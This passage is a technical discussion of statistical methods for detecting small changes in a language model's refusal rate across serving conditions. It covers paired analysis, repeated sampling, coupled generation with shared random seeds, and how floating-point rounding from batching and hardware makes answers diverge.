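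The programming test HumanEval, with 164 questions, shows how pairing and averaging combine. Wang gives these rounded figures for two typical models near 50% accuracy:

| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6% | 11% |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4% | 8% |
| Paired | 4% | 8% |
| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2% | 2–4% |

Either step alone helps modestly, because it leaves the other source of noise in place.

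Similar models tend to find the same questions hard, so pairing leaves little data noise. One model under two serving conditions should be even more similar, so averaging should help at least as much. This is an inference, because Wang measured only tests of correctness. The balance between prediction noise and data noise also depends on temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, prediction noise dominated at temperature 0.8 and data noise dominated at 0.2, while total noise was about the same. A tester who samples near temperature zero will gain less from extra answers.

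Fixing the random seed also reduces prediction noise and, unlike lowering the temperature, leaves the average score unchanged. Wang calls it brittle, arguing that it works only on exactly the same model. This objection is strong when the two models have different weights, but weaker when only the batch size changes, because the weights are then identical and the method depends only on how much rounding errors change the draws.

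Wang also points out a drawback of averaging. Suppose one model answers each of 100 true-or-false questions correctly 60% of the time and another does so 61% of the time. With enough answers, the difference becomes statistically significant, and so would a difference of a hundredth of a percentage point if it were consistent. A tester who collects thousands of answers therefore needs a separate standard for how large a shift matters.

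### More prompts or more answers

If new prompts are freely available, a tester with a fixed budget of answers should ask each prompt once. With *B* answers per condition, *n* = *B*/*K* and the variance is [*K* × Var(Δᵢ) + E(…)]/*B*, which is smallest at *K* = 1. Repeating prompts increases the variance more when the change affects them less evenly.

In the 400-prompt example, the refusal rate changed by the same amount on every borderline prompt. If it instead fell from 60% to 20% on half of them and rose from 40% to 60% on the other half, the net shift would still be one point, but Var(Δᵢ) would be 0.0099, eleven times as large. The table gives the expected *z* in both cases.

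| Prompts and answers per condition | All borderline prompts move together | They move in opposite directions |
|---|---|---|
| 400 prompts, 1 answer each | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 400 prompts, 10 answers each | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| 400 prompts, 100 answers each | 5.4 | 2.0 |
| 4,000 prompts, 1 answer each | 2.8 | 2.7 |

If a change in serving conditions shifts the refusal rate by a similar amount on every prompt, ten answers to each of 400 prompts give almost as much statistical power as one answer to each of 4,000, but if the shift varies between prompts, even a hundred answers per prompt cannot make up for having too few prompts.

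Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, compared ways of allocating a fixed number of calls to estimate accuracy on the MMLU exam. Asking every question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan that used a small pilot to decide how to allocate the remaining calls. That plan added new questions until none were left, and only then varied the wording of the instructions. Repetition was bound to do badly in this study because differences in difficulty between questions contribute fully to the error in an accuracy score.

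Good prompts are not free, however. Someone has to write each one, check that it is harmful or harmless as intended, and remove near-duplicates. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, worked out the best number of repeats when a new problem has a price. Adapted to a paired comparison, their formula is

*K*\* = √( E(…) × *c*ₚ / (Var(Δᵢ) × *c*₉) ),

where *c*ₚ is the cost of a new prompt and *c*₉ the cost of one answer under each condition. If the two costs are equal, the best *K* is about 7 when the borderline prompts move together and about 2 when they move in opposite directions.

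Zhou and colleagues found little benefit from repetition when they ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems at temperature 0.3. Even unlimited repetition could narrow the confidence interval for a model's score by only 14% for the median model and 23% at most, because models got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems. But they were measuring the precision of single scores, where differences in difficulty between problems account for most of the variance. Matching prompts removes that variance, so these limits don't apply to a comparison of two serving conditions.

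To choose *K* in advance, a tester needs to estimate Var(Δᵢ) from a pilot, but the variance of the observed differences between prompt averages greatly overstates it because it includes answer noise. In the original example with ten answers per prompt, the observed variance would be about 0.0058, of which 0.0049 is answer noise. A tester who treated all 0.0058 as real variation would wrongly conclude that more answers could not help. To correct the estimate, the tester can subtract the average over prompts of [*p̂*ᵢ(1 − *p̂*ᵢ) + *p̂*′ᵢ(1 − *p̂*′ᵢ)]/(*K* − 1), where the hats mark observed shares. In a check by Wang with five answers per question, the uncorrected estimate was off by about 70% even with 2,000 questions.

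The number of answers can also vary by prompt. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of AI evaluation, proposes a pilot that samples every question a few times, then divides the remaining budget in proportion to how variable each question's answers were. For refusals, this would send most of the budget to the borderline prompts. However, a small pilot can miss real variation. A model that refuses a prompt 90% of the time will refuse it in all five pilot answers with probability 0.59, and the procedure would then collect no more answers to that prompt.

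### How random refusals are

Averaging is worthwhile only if refusals vary from draw to draw. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured this variation with 876 harmful requests from the public AdvBench and HarmBench collections. Four small open models answered each request with five seeds at each of four temperatures, which gave 70,080 answers. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table shows the share of prompts whose labels differed across the five seeds.

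| Temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 4.9% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 9.9% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 17.2% | 11.3% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 23.6% | 12.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

Larsen calls these flip rates, but they are not comparable with ψ because five answers have more chances to disagree than the two that ψ compares. The changes at temperature 0, where the seed should have no effect, come from both numerical differences and inconsistent labelling.

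The share of prompts that change label also depends on the number of labels. Over all twenty combinations of temperature and seed, 24.9% of prompts changed label at least once. That falls to 17.8% if partial compliance counts as compliance, and to 11.4% if it counts as refusal. As in the 400-prompt example, a large majority of prompts never changed. Requests for copyrighted text were the least stable.

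Larsen also checked how often a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority label across all five seeds, using a larger Llama model as the judge. Agreement was 98.7% with greedy decoding and 90.3% at temperature 1. Taking the majority of three answers raised agreement at temperature 1 to 94.8%. These figures somewhat overstate agreement, since each answer is also one of the five that determine the majority. Larsen recommends one answer per prompt for greedy decoding, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones.

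That advice suits a tester who wants to label each prompt correctly. When the goal is to estimate a shift in the refusal rate, majority labels can hide or exaggerate it. If a prompt's refusal probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the majority label stays "refusal" although the chance of a harmful answer has quadrupled. In the 400-prompt example, majority voting over many answers would label about 20 of the 40 borderline prompts as refusals under A and almost none under B, turning a one-point shift into a five-point one. Using a single answer per prompt gives a noisy but unbiased estimate of the shift.

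Larsen also warns that testers with different seeds could reach contradictory conclusions about the same model. This is true for an individual prompt, but most of the errors cancel in the overall refusal rate. At temperature 1, on average 7.4% of Llama's answers to a prompt differed from the majority label for that prompt. Over 876 prompts, this implies a standard error from random answers of at most 0.9 points for one run and 1.3 points for the difference between two. Two testers would therefore report similar refusal rates, though neither could detect a one-point shift without averaging multiple answers to each prompt.

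Some testers do need the probability for each prompt, because it matters when users can retry. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that estimates of a prompt's failure probability stabilize after roughly 20 to 50 answers. Larsen found that the median expected number of attempts before the first compliant answer was two, among combinations of model and prompt that produced at least one. An average refusal rate does not measure this risk. Suppose a model refuses every prompt 90% of the time under one condition, while under another it always refuses nine prompts out of ten and never refuses the tenth. The average refusal rates are equal, but a user who tries each prompt ten times will get a harmful answer to about 65% of prompts under the first condition and 10% under the second.

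### Analysing repeated answers

The simplest analysis takes the difference between each prompt's two refusal shares and applies the paired standard error for graded scores to these *n* differences. This does not require estimating the two terms of the variance formula separately, because the spread of the differences already includes both.

Treating *K* answers to one prompt as if they were answers to *K* different prompts can make the standard error too small. In the case where borderline prompts move in opposite directions, a tester who treats ten answers to each of 400 prompts as 4,000 independent pairs would calculate a standard error of 0.37 points, when the correct value is 0.60. If those movements cancelled exactly, the true shift would be zero, but the tester would still report a significant shift in about 23% of tests. In a case where only total rates survived, *Emergent Misalignment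 Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) avoids this mistake by basing its confidence intervals on the 52 prompts rather than the 670 answers in each arm of the experiment.

Pooling *K* answers to each prompt as if they were independent understates the variance of a single model's score by a factor of 1 + (*K* − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between two answers to the same prompt. Zhou and colleagues found a median ρ of 0.74. At that value, with five runs, the pooled interval is about half as wide as it should be if the score is meant to apply to prompts beyond those tested. For the 99 problems in their study alone, the interval was about twice as wide as it should be.

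Both results are correct because they apply to different questions. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of statistical guidance from the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A tester can drop Var(Δᵢ) from the formula when checking only whether the refusal rate on these 400 prompts has changed, but must keep it to draw conclusions about harmful requests in general.

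A cluster bootstrap makes fewer assumptions about the shape of the data. It draws *n* prompts at random with replacement from the original *n*, keeping all the answers to each prompt together, and recalculates the shift. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results forms the confidence interval. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) used 5,000 such draws from 200 prompts and kept all the compared models' answers to each prompt together to preserve the pairing.

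The method needs a reasonable number of prompts. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) had 84 answers to each of only 20 items. For an effect on refusals, the bootstrap and the ordinary test roughly agreed, with p-values of 0.062 and 0.050. For harmful compliance, a rarer outcome, the p-values were 0.18 and 0.025, because some bootstrap draws contained almost no harmful answers, which made the standard error unstable. The study kept 0.025 as its main result. With 20 items, neither p-value deserves much confidence, and more answers to the same items would not have fixed this.

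The third option is a mixed-effects logistic model, which analyses every answer individually and estimates how prompts differ. If *c* is 0 under condition A and 1 under B, a suitable model is

log( *p*/(1 − *p*) ) = α + *u*ᵢ + (β + *v*ᵢ)*c*,

where *p* is the refusal probability for prompt *i* under condition *c*, *u*ᵢ describes how readily the model refuses that prompt and *v*ᵢ lets the effect of the condition vary between prompts. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) used a term like *u*ᵢ to handle repeated runs of the same prompts. In a comparison of serving conditions *v*ᵢ matters as well. Without it, the model assumes that the condition changes the log-odds of every prompt equally, and the standard error will be too small when that is false.

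Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, prefer Bayesian models of this kind to averaging first. They argue that averaging discards the variation between repeats and encourages overconfidence. For an average shift with the same *K* for every prompt, the spread of the prompt-level differences already includes that variation, so the objection does not apply. Their models are more useful when some prompts have many more answers than others, or when prompts fall into categories with few members. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* found that, on a test of AI agents, such models' estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a cluster bootstrap.

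NIST likewise reports that mixed models give narrower intervals but require extra assumptions. One common assumption is that *u*ᵢ follows a bell curve, which fits poorly when most prompts are refused either 0% or 100% of the time. The models also estimate the effect in log-odds, which the tester must convert to percentage points. For a single shift measured on a few hundred prompts, the plain average of prompt-level differences is easier to check and loses little precision.

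## Giving both conditions the same random numbers

A tester can reduce the noise from random answers by averaging more of them, or, without collecting extra answers, by using the same random numbers under both conditions so that chance shifts both results in the same direction. Simulation researchers call the second method common random numbers. To compare two designs for a bank counter, they simulate both with the same customers arriving at the same times. If each design had its own random customers, one might look slower only because more people happened to arrive.

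Glasserman and Yao (1992), in *Some Guidelines and Guarantees for Common Random Numbers*, start from the identity behind the gain from matched prompts. For any two random outcomes *X* and *Y*,

Var(*X* − *Y*) = Var(*X*) + Var(*Y*) − 2 Cov(*X*, *Y*).

Sharing random numbers doesn't change the expected difference in refusal rates or the variance of either rate, so it can improve precision only by increasing the covariance between them. Matched prompts already create covariance because some prompts are refused more often than others, and shared random numbers can add more within each prompt.

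The added covariance need not be positive. Sharing helps when both systems respond to a random input in the same direction and when similar inputs produce similar outputs. Wright and Ramsay (1979), in *On the Effectiveness of Common Random Numbers*, reported an inventory simulation in which sharing produced a negative correlation, which makes the comparison noisier. Glasserman and Yao prove that, under mild conditions, the variance of the difference shrinks to zero as the two systems converge, provided that each random number serves the same purpose in both, a condition they call synchronization. If the correlation is zero, the comparison is as precise as one with independent draws, as *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) notes in a study of a simulated economy.

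### Coupled generation, token by token

Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, applied the idea to language models. Their method uses Gumbel-max sampling, a way of drawing a random token by adding noise to every candidate. For each token *i* in the vocabulary, the software draws a uniform random number *u* between 0 and 1 and computes the noise *g*ᵢ = −log(−log *u*). It then emits the token with the largest value of log *p*ᵢ + *g*ᵢ. Token *i* wins with probability exactly *p*ᵢ, so the result is an ordinary random draw. Coupled generation proceeds as follows:

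1. The shared seed produces one noise value for every token in the vocabulary.
2. Each condition computes its own probabilities for the next token.
3. Each condition adds the same noise values to the logarithms of its own probabilities and emits the winner.
4. The seed produces a fresh set of noise values for the next position, and both conditions continue from their own text.

If the two conditions compute identical probabilities, the same random numbers give identical answers. If the probabilities differ, sharing random numbers changes only how the answers are paired, and each answer taken alone still has its condition's usual distribution.

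*Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) describes an equivalent procedure in version 0.23.0 of vLLM. For each token, the program draws a number from an exponential distribution, divides the token's probability by it and emits the token with the largest result. Suppose an apologetic opening has probability 0.50 under condition A and 0.48 under B, and a helpful opening has the remaining probability. If the shared draws are 0.80 for the apology and 1.00 for the helpful opening, the program emits the apology under both conditions (0.63 against 0.50 under A, and 0.60 against 0.52 under B). If the apology's draw is 0.95, the program still emits the apology under A (0.53 against 0.50) but emits the helpful opening under B (0.51 against 0.52). The openings differ only when the apology's draw divided by the helpful opening's draw falls between 0.48/0.52 and 1, which happens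 2% of the time.

The simpler method of laying the probabilities end to end on a line also works for two options, but it is less stable with more than two. Suppose three openings have probabilities 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40 under A, and 0.32, 0.30 and 0.38 under B. Both boundaries on the line move by 0.02, so 4% of random numbers select a different opening, although only 2% of the probability has moved. With Gumbel-max sampling, about 2.6% do. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a change near the start of the line can move every later boundary.

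Gumbel-max sampling avoids this because of its counterfactual stability. If the same noise produces one token under A and a different token under B, the second token must have gained probability relative to the first. PyTorch samples this way by default. Corvelo Benz and colleagues expect other samplers to benefit too, but less.

### Flips under independent and shared draws

Consider a prompt that the model refuses with probability *p* under A and *p*′ under B, and suppose for now that a single choice between two tokens settles the matter. With independent draws, the two labels differ with probability

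*p*(1 − *p*′) + *p*′(1 − *p*).

With coupled draws, whichever condition is more likely to refuse does so whenever the other does. The labels then differ with probability

|*p* − *p*′|.

For *p* = 0.50 and *p*′ = 0.48, independent draws flip the label half the time and coupled draws flip it 2% of the time. The expected shift is two percentage points in both cases, but coupling reduces the variance of the difference from 0.4996 to 0.0196, so one coupled pair of answers is as informative as about 25 independent pairs. No other way of sharing random numbers can lower the variance further, because the probabilities of a flip in each direction must differ by |*p* − *p*′|, and the total probability of a flip is therefore at least that large.

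In the 400-prompt example, where refusal falls from 50% to 40% on 40 borderline prompts, ideal coupling would replace the 12 flips one way and 8 the other with about four flips, all in the same direction. The flip rate and the shift are then both 0.01, and the paired variance formula gives a standard error of √(0.0099/400), or 0.50 points. The expected *z* rises from 0.9 to about 2.0, still with one answer per prompt under each condition. Independent draws would need about five to reach that precision.

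This gain in precision does not fully carry over to a test based on so few flips. When all flips go one way, the mid-p version of McNemar's test needs five of them for significance at the 5% level, and ideal coupling would produce that many in only about 37% of tests. More repeats solve the problem. With *K* coupled pairs per prompt, the variance is

Var(δ̂) = [ Var(Δᵢ) + E( |Δᵢ| − Δᵢ² )/*K* ] / *n*,

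where Δᵢ is again the change in prompt *i*'s refusal probability. Ten pairs per prompt would raise the expected *z* to 4.7, compared with 2.6 for ten independent answers per condition. Two coupled pairs would roughly match those ten independent answers.

### How much coupling helped in practice

Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove their main results for answers of one token. They first show that independent generation has a larger variance than coupled generation by twice the covariance between the two scores. (This must be the covariance within a prompt, since matched prompts have already removed the part that comes from differences between prompts.) They then give two cases in which that covariance is positive:

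- If both models always choose between the same two tokens, any counterfactually stable sampler reduces the variance.
- If the models can emit any token but only one is correct, Gumbel-max sampling reduces the variance as long as their probabilities are similar enough. The proof shows that a sufficient degree of similarity exists but does not say how much.

The first case is the closest to a refuse-or-comply choice, but it doesn't require sampling. Corvelo Benz and colleagues point out that a tester could read the two probabilities directly and subtract them. The practical argument for coupling therefore depends on the experiments with answers that are harder to summarize.

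Their main experiments compared Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and three quantized versions of the largest, one at 8 bits and two at 4 bits. Each model answered every MMLU question ten times at temperature 0.7, each time with a new seed. On the college computer science questions, comparing the 1- and 3-billion-parameter models with coupling took 40% fewer samples for the same error in the estimated difference. For sufficiently similar models, the reduction reached 75%. For very different models, the scores were almost uncorrelated and coupling had almost no effect.

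Coupling saved at least 10% of the samples for about 40% of pairs from eight Qwen models on the computer science questions, 61% on grade-school mathematics and 32% on programming problems. Some of those pairs combined models of different sizes or generations, which are much less alike than one model under two serving conditions. The benefit shrinks as models become less similar, but the results suggest that Wang's objection that shared seeds work only on exactly the same model is too strong.

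Long answers are harder to keep coupled. Once two answers differ by a word, the model continues from different text, so the shared random numbers are applied to different probabilities. An extra word in one answer also shifts its later tokens, so they no longer use the same random numbers as the matching tokens in the other answer. If each token had a 0.5% chance of differing, 39% of answer pairs would diverge within 100 tokens.

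If the two answers separate only after the model has settled whether to refuse, they will still agree on refusal. Coupling should therefore work nearly as well as in the two-token case when the opening of the answer settles it. If the model reasons for several paragraphs first, the answers have many chances to separate before that point, and refusals should flip more often than |*p* − *p*′|. This is an inference from how the method works, since Corvelo Benz and colleagues did not measure refusals.

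*Scoring What Matters* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested coupling on open-ended answers of up to 768 tokens. It compared a small Qwen model with three later stages of its training, using 128 prompts, 16 answers per prompt from each version and a judge model that scored answers from 1 to 10. Shared token noise reduced the standard error to between 0.83 and 0.88 of its value under independent sampling. Independent sampling would need 1.3 to 1.5 times as many answers to reach the same precision, so the gain was far below the ideal.

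The models in that test had changed substantially, by up to 250 steps of reinforcement learning. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues compared two small models, Qwen and SmolLM2, with versions that had received only eight tiny training updates. The original and three updated versions of each model gave 64 answers to each of 32 prompts, or 8,192 answers per model. With independent sampling, nearly every answer was different. With shared noise, there were about 5,400 distinct answers from Qwen and 3,070 from SmolLM2. If all four versions had always agreed, there would have been 2,048. Many long answers therefore stayed identical despite a small change in the weights. The models ran at 32-bit precision, which is higher than most services use.

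Zhang and colleagues also coupled whole answers instead of tokens. Their procedure samples an answer from the original model and computes its probability under both versions. If the answer is at least as probable under the updated model, the procedure reuses it for that model. Otherwise, it reuses the answer with probability equal to the updated model's probability divided by the original's. If it rejects the answer, it draws a replacement from the answers that are more probable under the updated model than under the original. The standard error was 0.72 to 0.77 times its value under independent sampling. Coupling whole answers avoids drifting text, but it takes extra generation and requires the probability of each complete answer under both conditions.

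### Why the flip rate changes meaning

Sharing random numbers changes how the answers are paired, which can affect the flip rate but not the expected shift, because the shift is a difference of averages. The table applies the two flip formulas to the 400-prompt example, to a version in which borderline prompts move in opposite directions, and to a version with no change.

| Change on the 40 borderline prompts | Shift (points) | Flip rate, independent draws | Flip rate, ideal coupling | Expected *z*, independent | Expected *z*, coupled |
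|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (50% under both conditions) | 0 | 5.0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| All fall from 50% to 40% | 1 | 5.0% | 1.0% | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| Half fall from 60% to 20%, half rise from 40% to 60% | 1 | 5.4% | 3.0% | 0.9 | 1.2 |

With independent draws, the flip rate is about 5% in every row, so it mainly measures how random the model's answers are. With ideal coupling, it equals the average absolute change in refusal probability, so a coupled test can reveal opposite changes that cancel out in the shift. Real answers can diverge even when the draws are shared, so the coupled flip rate is only an upper limit on that average. Testers who report a flip rate have to state whether the draws were shared, because a change of test design alone could lower the rate from 5% to 1%.

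Win-rates, the share of prompts on which one model's answer beats another's, have the same problem. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with three models and two prompts. The first model gives the preferred answer with probabilities 0.40 and 1.00, the second with 0.48 and 0.90, and the third with 0.50 and 0.89. The third has the highest average win-rate under independent draws, but the first has the highest under coupling, and collecting more samples doesn't change this. In their experiment with 500 chatbot questions and GPT-4o as the judge, the 8-billion-parameter Llama tied with its 8-bit version for first place under independent generation but ranked first alone under coupling, partly because sharing noise produced more ties.

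Both rankings are correct, because the two procedures measure different quantities. For refusals, it is safest to label each answer separately. A judge that instead compares two answers and picks the one that is more of a refusal may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Zhang and colleagues show that, with such circular preferences, one of two models with identical output distributions can win every comparison or lose every one, depending only on how the answers are paired.

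### Assigning the seeds

The tester should derive a separate seed from each combination of prompt and repeat number, and use that seed under both conditions. Zhang and colleagues do this by hashing, which turns a text label into a number that looks random but is always the same for that label. They apply the SHA-256 function to a label such as "prompt 17, repeat 3" and use the first eight hexadecimal digits of the result as the seed. The label must not include the name of the serving condition, or the two conditions will receive different seeds.

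Using one seed for all prompts can invalidate the test, because every prompt then receives the same noise at the same position. Ali demonstrated this with Qwen 2.5 7B, which answered the same 500 multiple-choice questions in each of 100 rounds. When all questions in a round shared a seed, the shares of A, B, C and D answers varied between rounds 11.8 times as much as expected. With a separate seed for each answer, the ratio was 1.03. The problem was not visible in the number of correct answers per round, because noise that favoured the letter B helped on some questions and hurt on others.

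Refusals don't balance out in this way, because noise that favours an apologetic opening favours it on every borderline prompt. If all 40 borderline prompts in the example depended on the choice between the same two opening tokens, a single shared seed would flip all of them in 10% of tests and none in the other 90%. The estimated shift would then be either ten points or zero, when the true shift is one point. The usual standard error would also be badly wrong, because it assumes independent prompts.

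Testers also have to set a seed for each request rather than one for the whole program. Ali reports that vLLM 0.23.0 gives each request with its own seed a separate random number generator, so the request's noise does not depend on its position in the batch. With a single seed for the whole program, the numbers a request receives can depend on which other requests are running, which would break the coupling in a comparison of batch sizes. Seed handling can change between versions, so testers should check the documentation for the exact version they are testing and record that version.

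As with independent answers, several repeats, each with a new seed, are better than one. The analysis then has to preserve the pairing, which a standard error based on the spread of the prompt-level differences does automatically. A formula that adds the answer noise of the two conditions ignores the pairing and, with ten coupled pairs per prompt in the 400-prompt example, would give a standard error of 0.38 points instead of the correct 0.21. The earlier correction for estimating Var(Δᵢ) from a pilot also assumes independent draws. Under coupling, the tester should instead subtract the variance of the *K* paired differences within each prompt, divided by *K*. A mixed-effects model needs an additional term for each pair of answers that share a seed.

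### What can break the coupling

Two programs can use the same seed differently. One may use Gumbel-max sampling and the other the line method, or both may draw the same noise but assign it to tokens in a different order. If one version of a model has a few extra entries in its vocabulary, it uses more random numbers at each position, so the two versions get different random numbers after the first token. Corvelo Benz and colleagues had this problem with some Mistral and Qwen models, so they always drew noise for the longer vocabulary and gave the missing tokens zero probability.

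Speculative decoding creates a similar problem because its rejection rule also uses random numbers, and how many it uses varies with the number of rejected tokens. Glasserman and Yao warned of this difficulty with accept-or-reject methods in general, since such methods can use an unlimited number of random numbers for one result. A test that uses speculative decoding in only one condition would probably lose the coupling at once, even if the answers in both conditions follow exactly the same distribution.

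*Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) describes the same failure in simulated epidemics. Two runs start from the same seed, but once an intervention changes who becomes infected, later events receive different random numbers. The paper proposes computing each number by hashing a description of the event that uses it, instead of taking the next number in a sequence. A language-model sampler could hash the prompt, repeat, position and token. An extra draw in one condition would then not change the random numbers used for the other draws. This method requires control over the sampling code.

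Closed services seldom allow that control. Corvelo Benz and colleagues observe that coupling needs only the next-token probabilities, so a provider can use it internally on a proprietary model. A customer who receives neither full probabilities nor a dependable seed has to average independent answers. Coupling gains nothing when one condition uses greedy decoding, because *p*′ is then 0 or 1 and the two formulas for the flip probability give the same value.

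Losing the coupling does not bias the estimated shift, but a tester who chose the sample size assuming coupling will have too few answers for the planned precision. A tester with several repeats per prompt can check for lost coupling without collecting more answers, by comparing the flip rate between answers to the same prompt that share a seed with the rate between those that do not. In the 400-prompt example, ideal coupling would give flip rates of 1% with a shared seed and 5% without. If the two rates are about equal, sharing the seed has had no effect.

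## Whether a shared seed survives a change of serving setup

A shared seed fixes the random numbers used in sampling but not the probabilities being sampled from. Two serving conditions can produce different answers from the same weights, sampling code and seeds because they round arithmetic differently. Wang's complaint that shared seeds are brittle is therefore partly right even for a single model. For a refusal test, it matters whether the two answers diverge before or after it is determined that the model will refuse or comply.

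### Why the same request produces different numbers

Computers round most fractions, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1, whose exact total is 1.0043. In BF16, a 16-bit format that many models use, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives about 0.0043, which is more than half of that gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Adding them to 1 one at a time gives 1, because each is less than half of the gap and is rounded away. In the 32-bit format FP32, both orders give the same total.

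A language model computes sums of thousands of terms for every token, and the order of addition depends on how the GPU divides the work. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains how batch size affects this order. With many requests in a batch, each GPU core can compute a complete sum. With only a few, some cores would be idle, so the kernel (the GPU routine doing the calculation) may split each sum among several cores and combine the parts, which changes the order of addition. Spreading a model over more GPUs also splits sums, and a different type of GPU may use instructions that add in another order.

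Thinking Machines Lab attributes varying output in ordinary text generation to batch size, which changes unpredictably. It rejects the common explanation, a version of which Yuan and colleagues give, that the variation arises because GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order. Its researchers repeated a matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one GPU and got exactly the same result every time, and they point out that the usual calculations in a language model contain no step in which the finishing order matters. If this is right, a tester who controls the whole server and sends the same requests in the same batches should get repeatable answers, but a customer of a hosted service cannot control the batches.

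### From a rounding difference to a different answer

Rounding differences are usually too small to change a token unless two candidates are nearly tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% under one setup, but under another "have" was slightly ahead, at 46.65% to 46.64%. Greedy decoding therefore picks a different word in each setup. With these probabilities, sampling with shared Gumbel noise would pick different words for only about 3% of seeds. But sampling can produce a difference at any token whose probability has changed, whereas greedy decoding can do so only at near-ties.

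*A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) reports an experiment that roughly shows how often this happens. Speculative decoding checks several proposed tokens in one pass, which changes the order in which numbers are added. Kaplan used the same unmodified model to propose and check tokens, so the rejection rule should have accepted every proposal, but it rejected 0.7% of them. Under that rule, the rejection rate equals the average share of probability that differs between the two calculations, so even ideally shared random numbers would select different tokens about 0.7% of the time.

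Once one token differs, the answers diverge, but they can still agree on refusal if it was already determined before that token. The table applies Kaplan's rate to a prompt that the model refuses half the time under both conditions. It assumes that the refusal labels match if the answers are still identical when refusal is determined, and are independent otherwise.

| Tokens before refusal is settled | Pairs that have already diverged | Flip rate with a shared seed | Correlation between the labels |
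|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7% | 3% | 0.93 |
| 100 | 50% | 25% | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 50% | 0.00 |

With different seeds, the flip rate would be 50% in every row. The correlations are inferred from one rate measured on one model, and the true rate will vary with the hardware and the text. At the measured rate, pairing seeds would not help with a model that reasons for a thousand tokens before answering.

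### How quickly answers diverge in practice

Thinking Machines Lab asked a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, each 1,000 tokens long. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The test used one factual prompt, so it shows that batching can change an answer but not how often it changes whether a model refuses.

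Yuan and colleagues tested more setups, running four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. For a reasoning model based on Qwen, greedy answers to over 90% of MATH500 problems differed between setups in BF16, many of them from an early token, compared with 2.2% in FP32. On AIME 2024, a contest with 30 mathematics problems, the standard deviation of that model's accuracy across setups was 9.15 percentage points in BF16, or almost three problems, and zero in FP32. For a Qwen model that does not write out long reasoning, it was 1.7 points in BF16. This fits the prediction that long reasoning makes final outcomes more sensitive to rounding, although the tests measured correctness, not refusal.

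The same study contains indirect evidence about seeds above temperature zero. The ordinary Qwen model answered each AIME problem 64 times at temperature 0.7, and its average score was the same in all six FP32 setups tested. This would be unlikely if each setup had drawn fresh random answers, so the random draws probably carried over between setups. The other three models' average scores varied between FP32 setups, with standard deviations of 0.13 to 0.74 points. Higher precision therefore helps a shared seed give the same results in different setups but does not guarantee it.

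Yuan and colleagues conclude that testers who sample in BF16 may need many more runs for the same statistical confidence. The shared seed offers a different explanation for their results. If rounding breaks the coupling between setups but barely changes the probabilities, each setup in effect draws a fresh random sample, with the usual sampling error. When the coupling survives, all setups repeat the same sampling error and agree closely, but their average is no nearer to the model's true score. The coupling does help testers measure the difference between two setups, because the shared error cancels.

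Changing the hardware also changes a model's answers. Kaplan ran one model with greedy decoding on a desktop GPU and a laptop, and the outputs diverged after a few hundred tokens. Many refusals are decided well before that point.

### Whether refusals outlast the wording

Larsen also compared the wording of his greedy answers, where running five seeds amounted to running the same test five times. Llama 3.1 8B's answers matched character for character across all five runs for 73.4% of prompts, compared with only 17.6% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Larsen attributes the variation to rounding in batched processing.

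Qwen's labels were much more stable than its wording. Of the 876 prompts, 81 received more than one label. For 9 of those, all five answers were identical, so the judge model alone caused the change. The other 72 were among the 722 prompts whose wording varied, so nine out of ten of those prompts kept the same label in all five runs.

This is weaker evidence for a surviving correlation than it seems. Most of the requests are plainly harmful, and a model that refuses a prompt every time will give matching labels even if the two answers are independent. Only prompts that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers can show whether a shared seed keeps the labels correlated. Larsen's runs were greedy, so they cannot settle this. No published study appears to have measured how strongly refusals correlate when two serving setups share a seed above temperature zero, so the claim that refusals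 stay correlated after the wording diverges remains a plausible inference.

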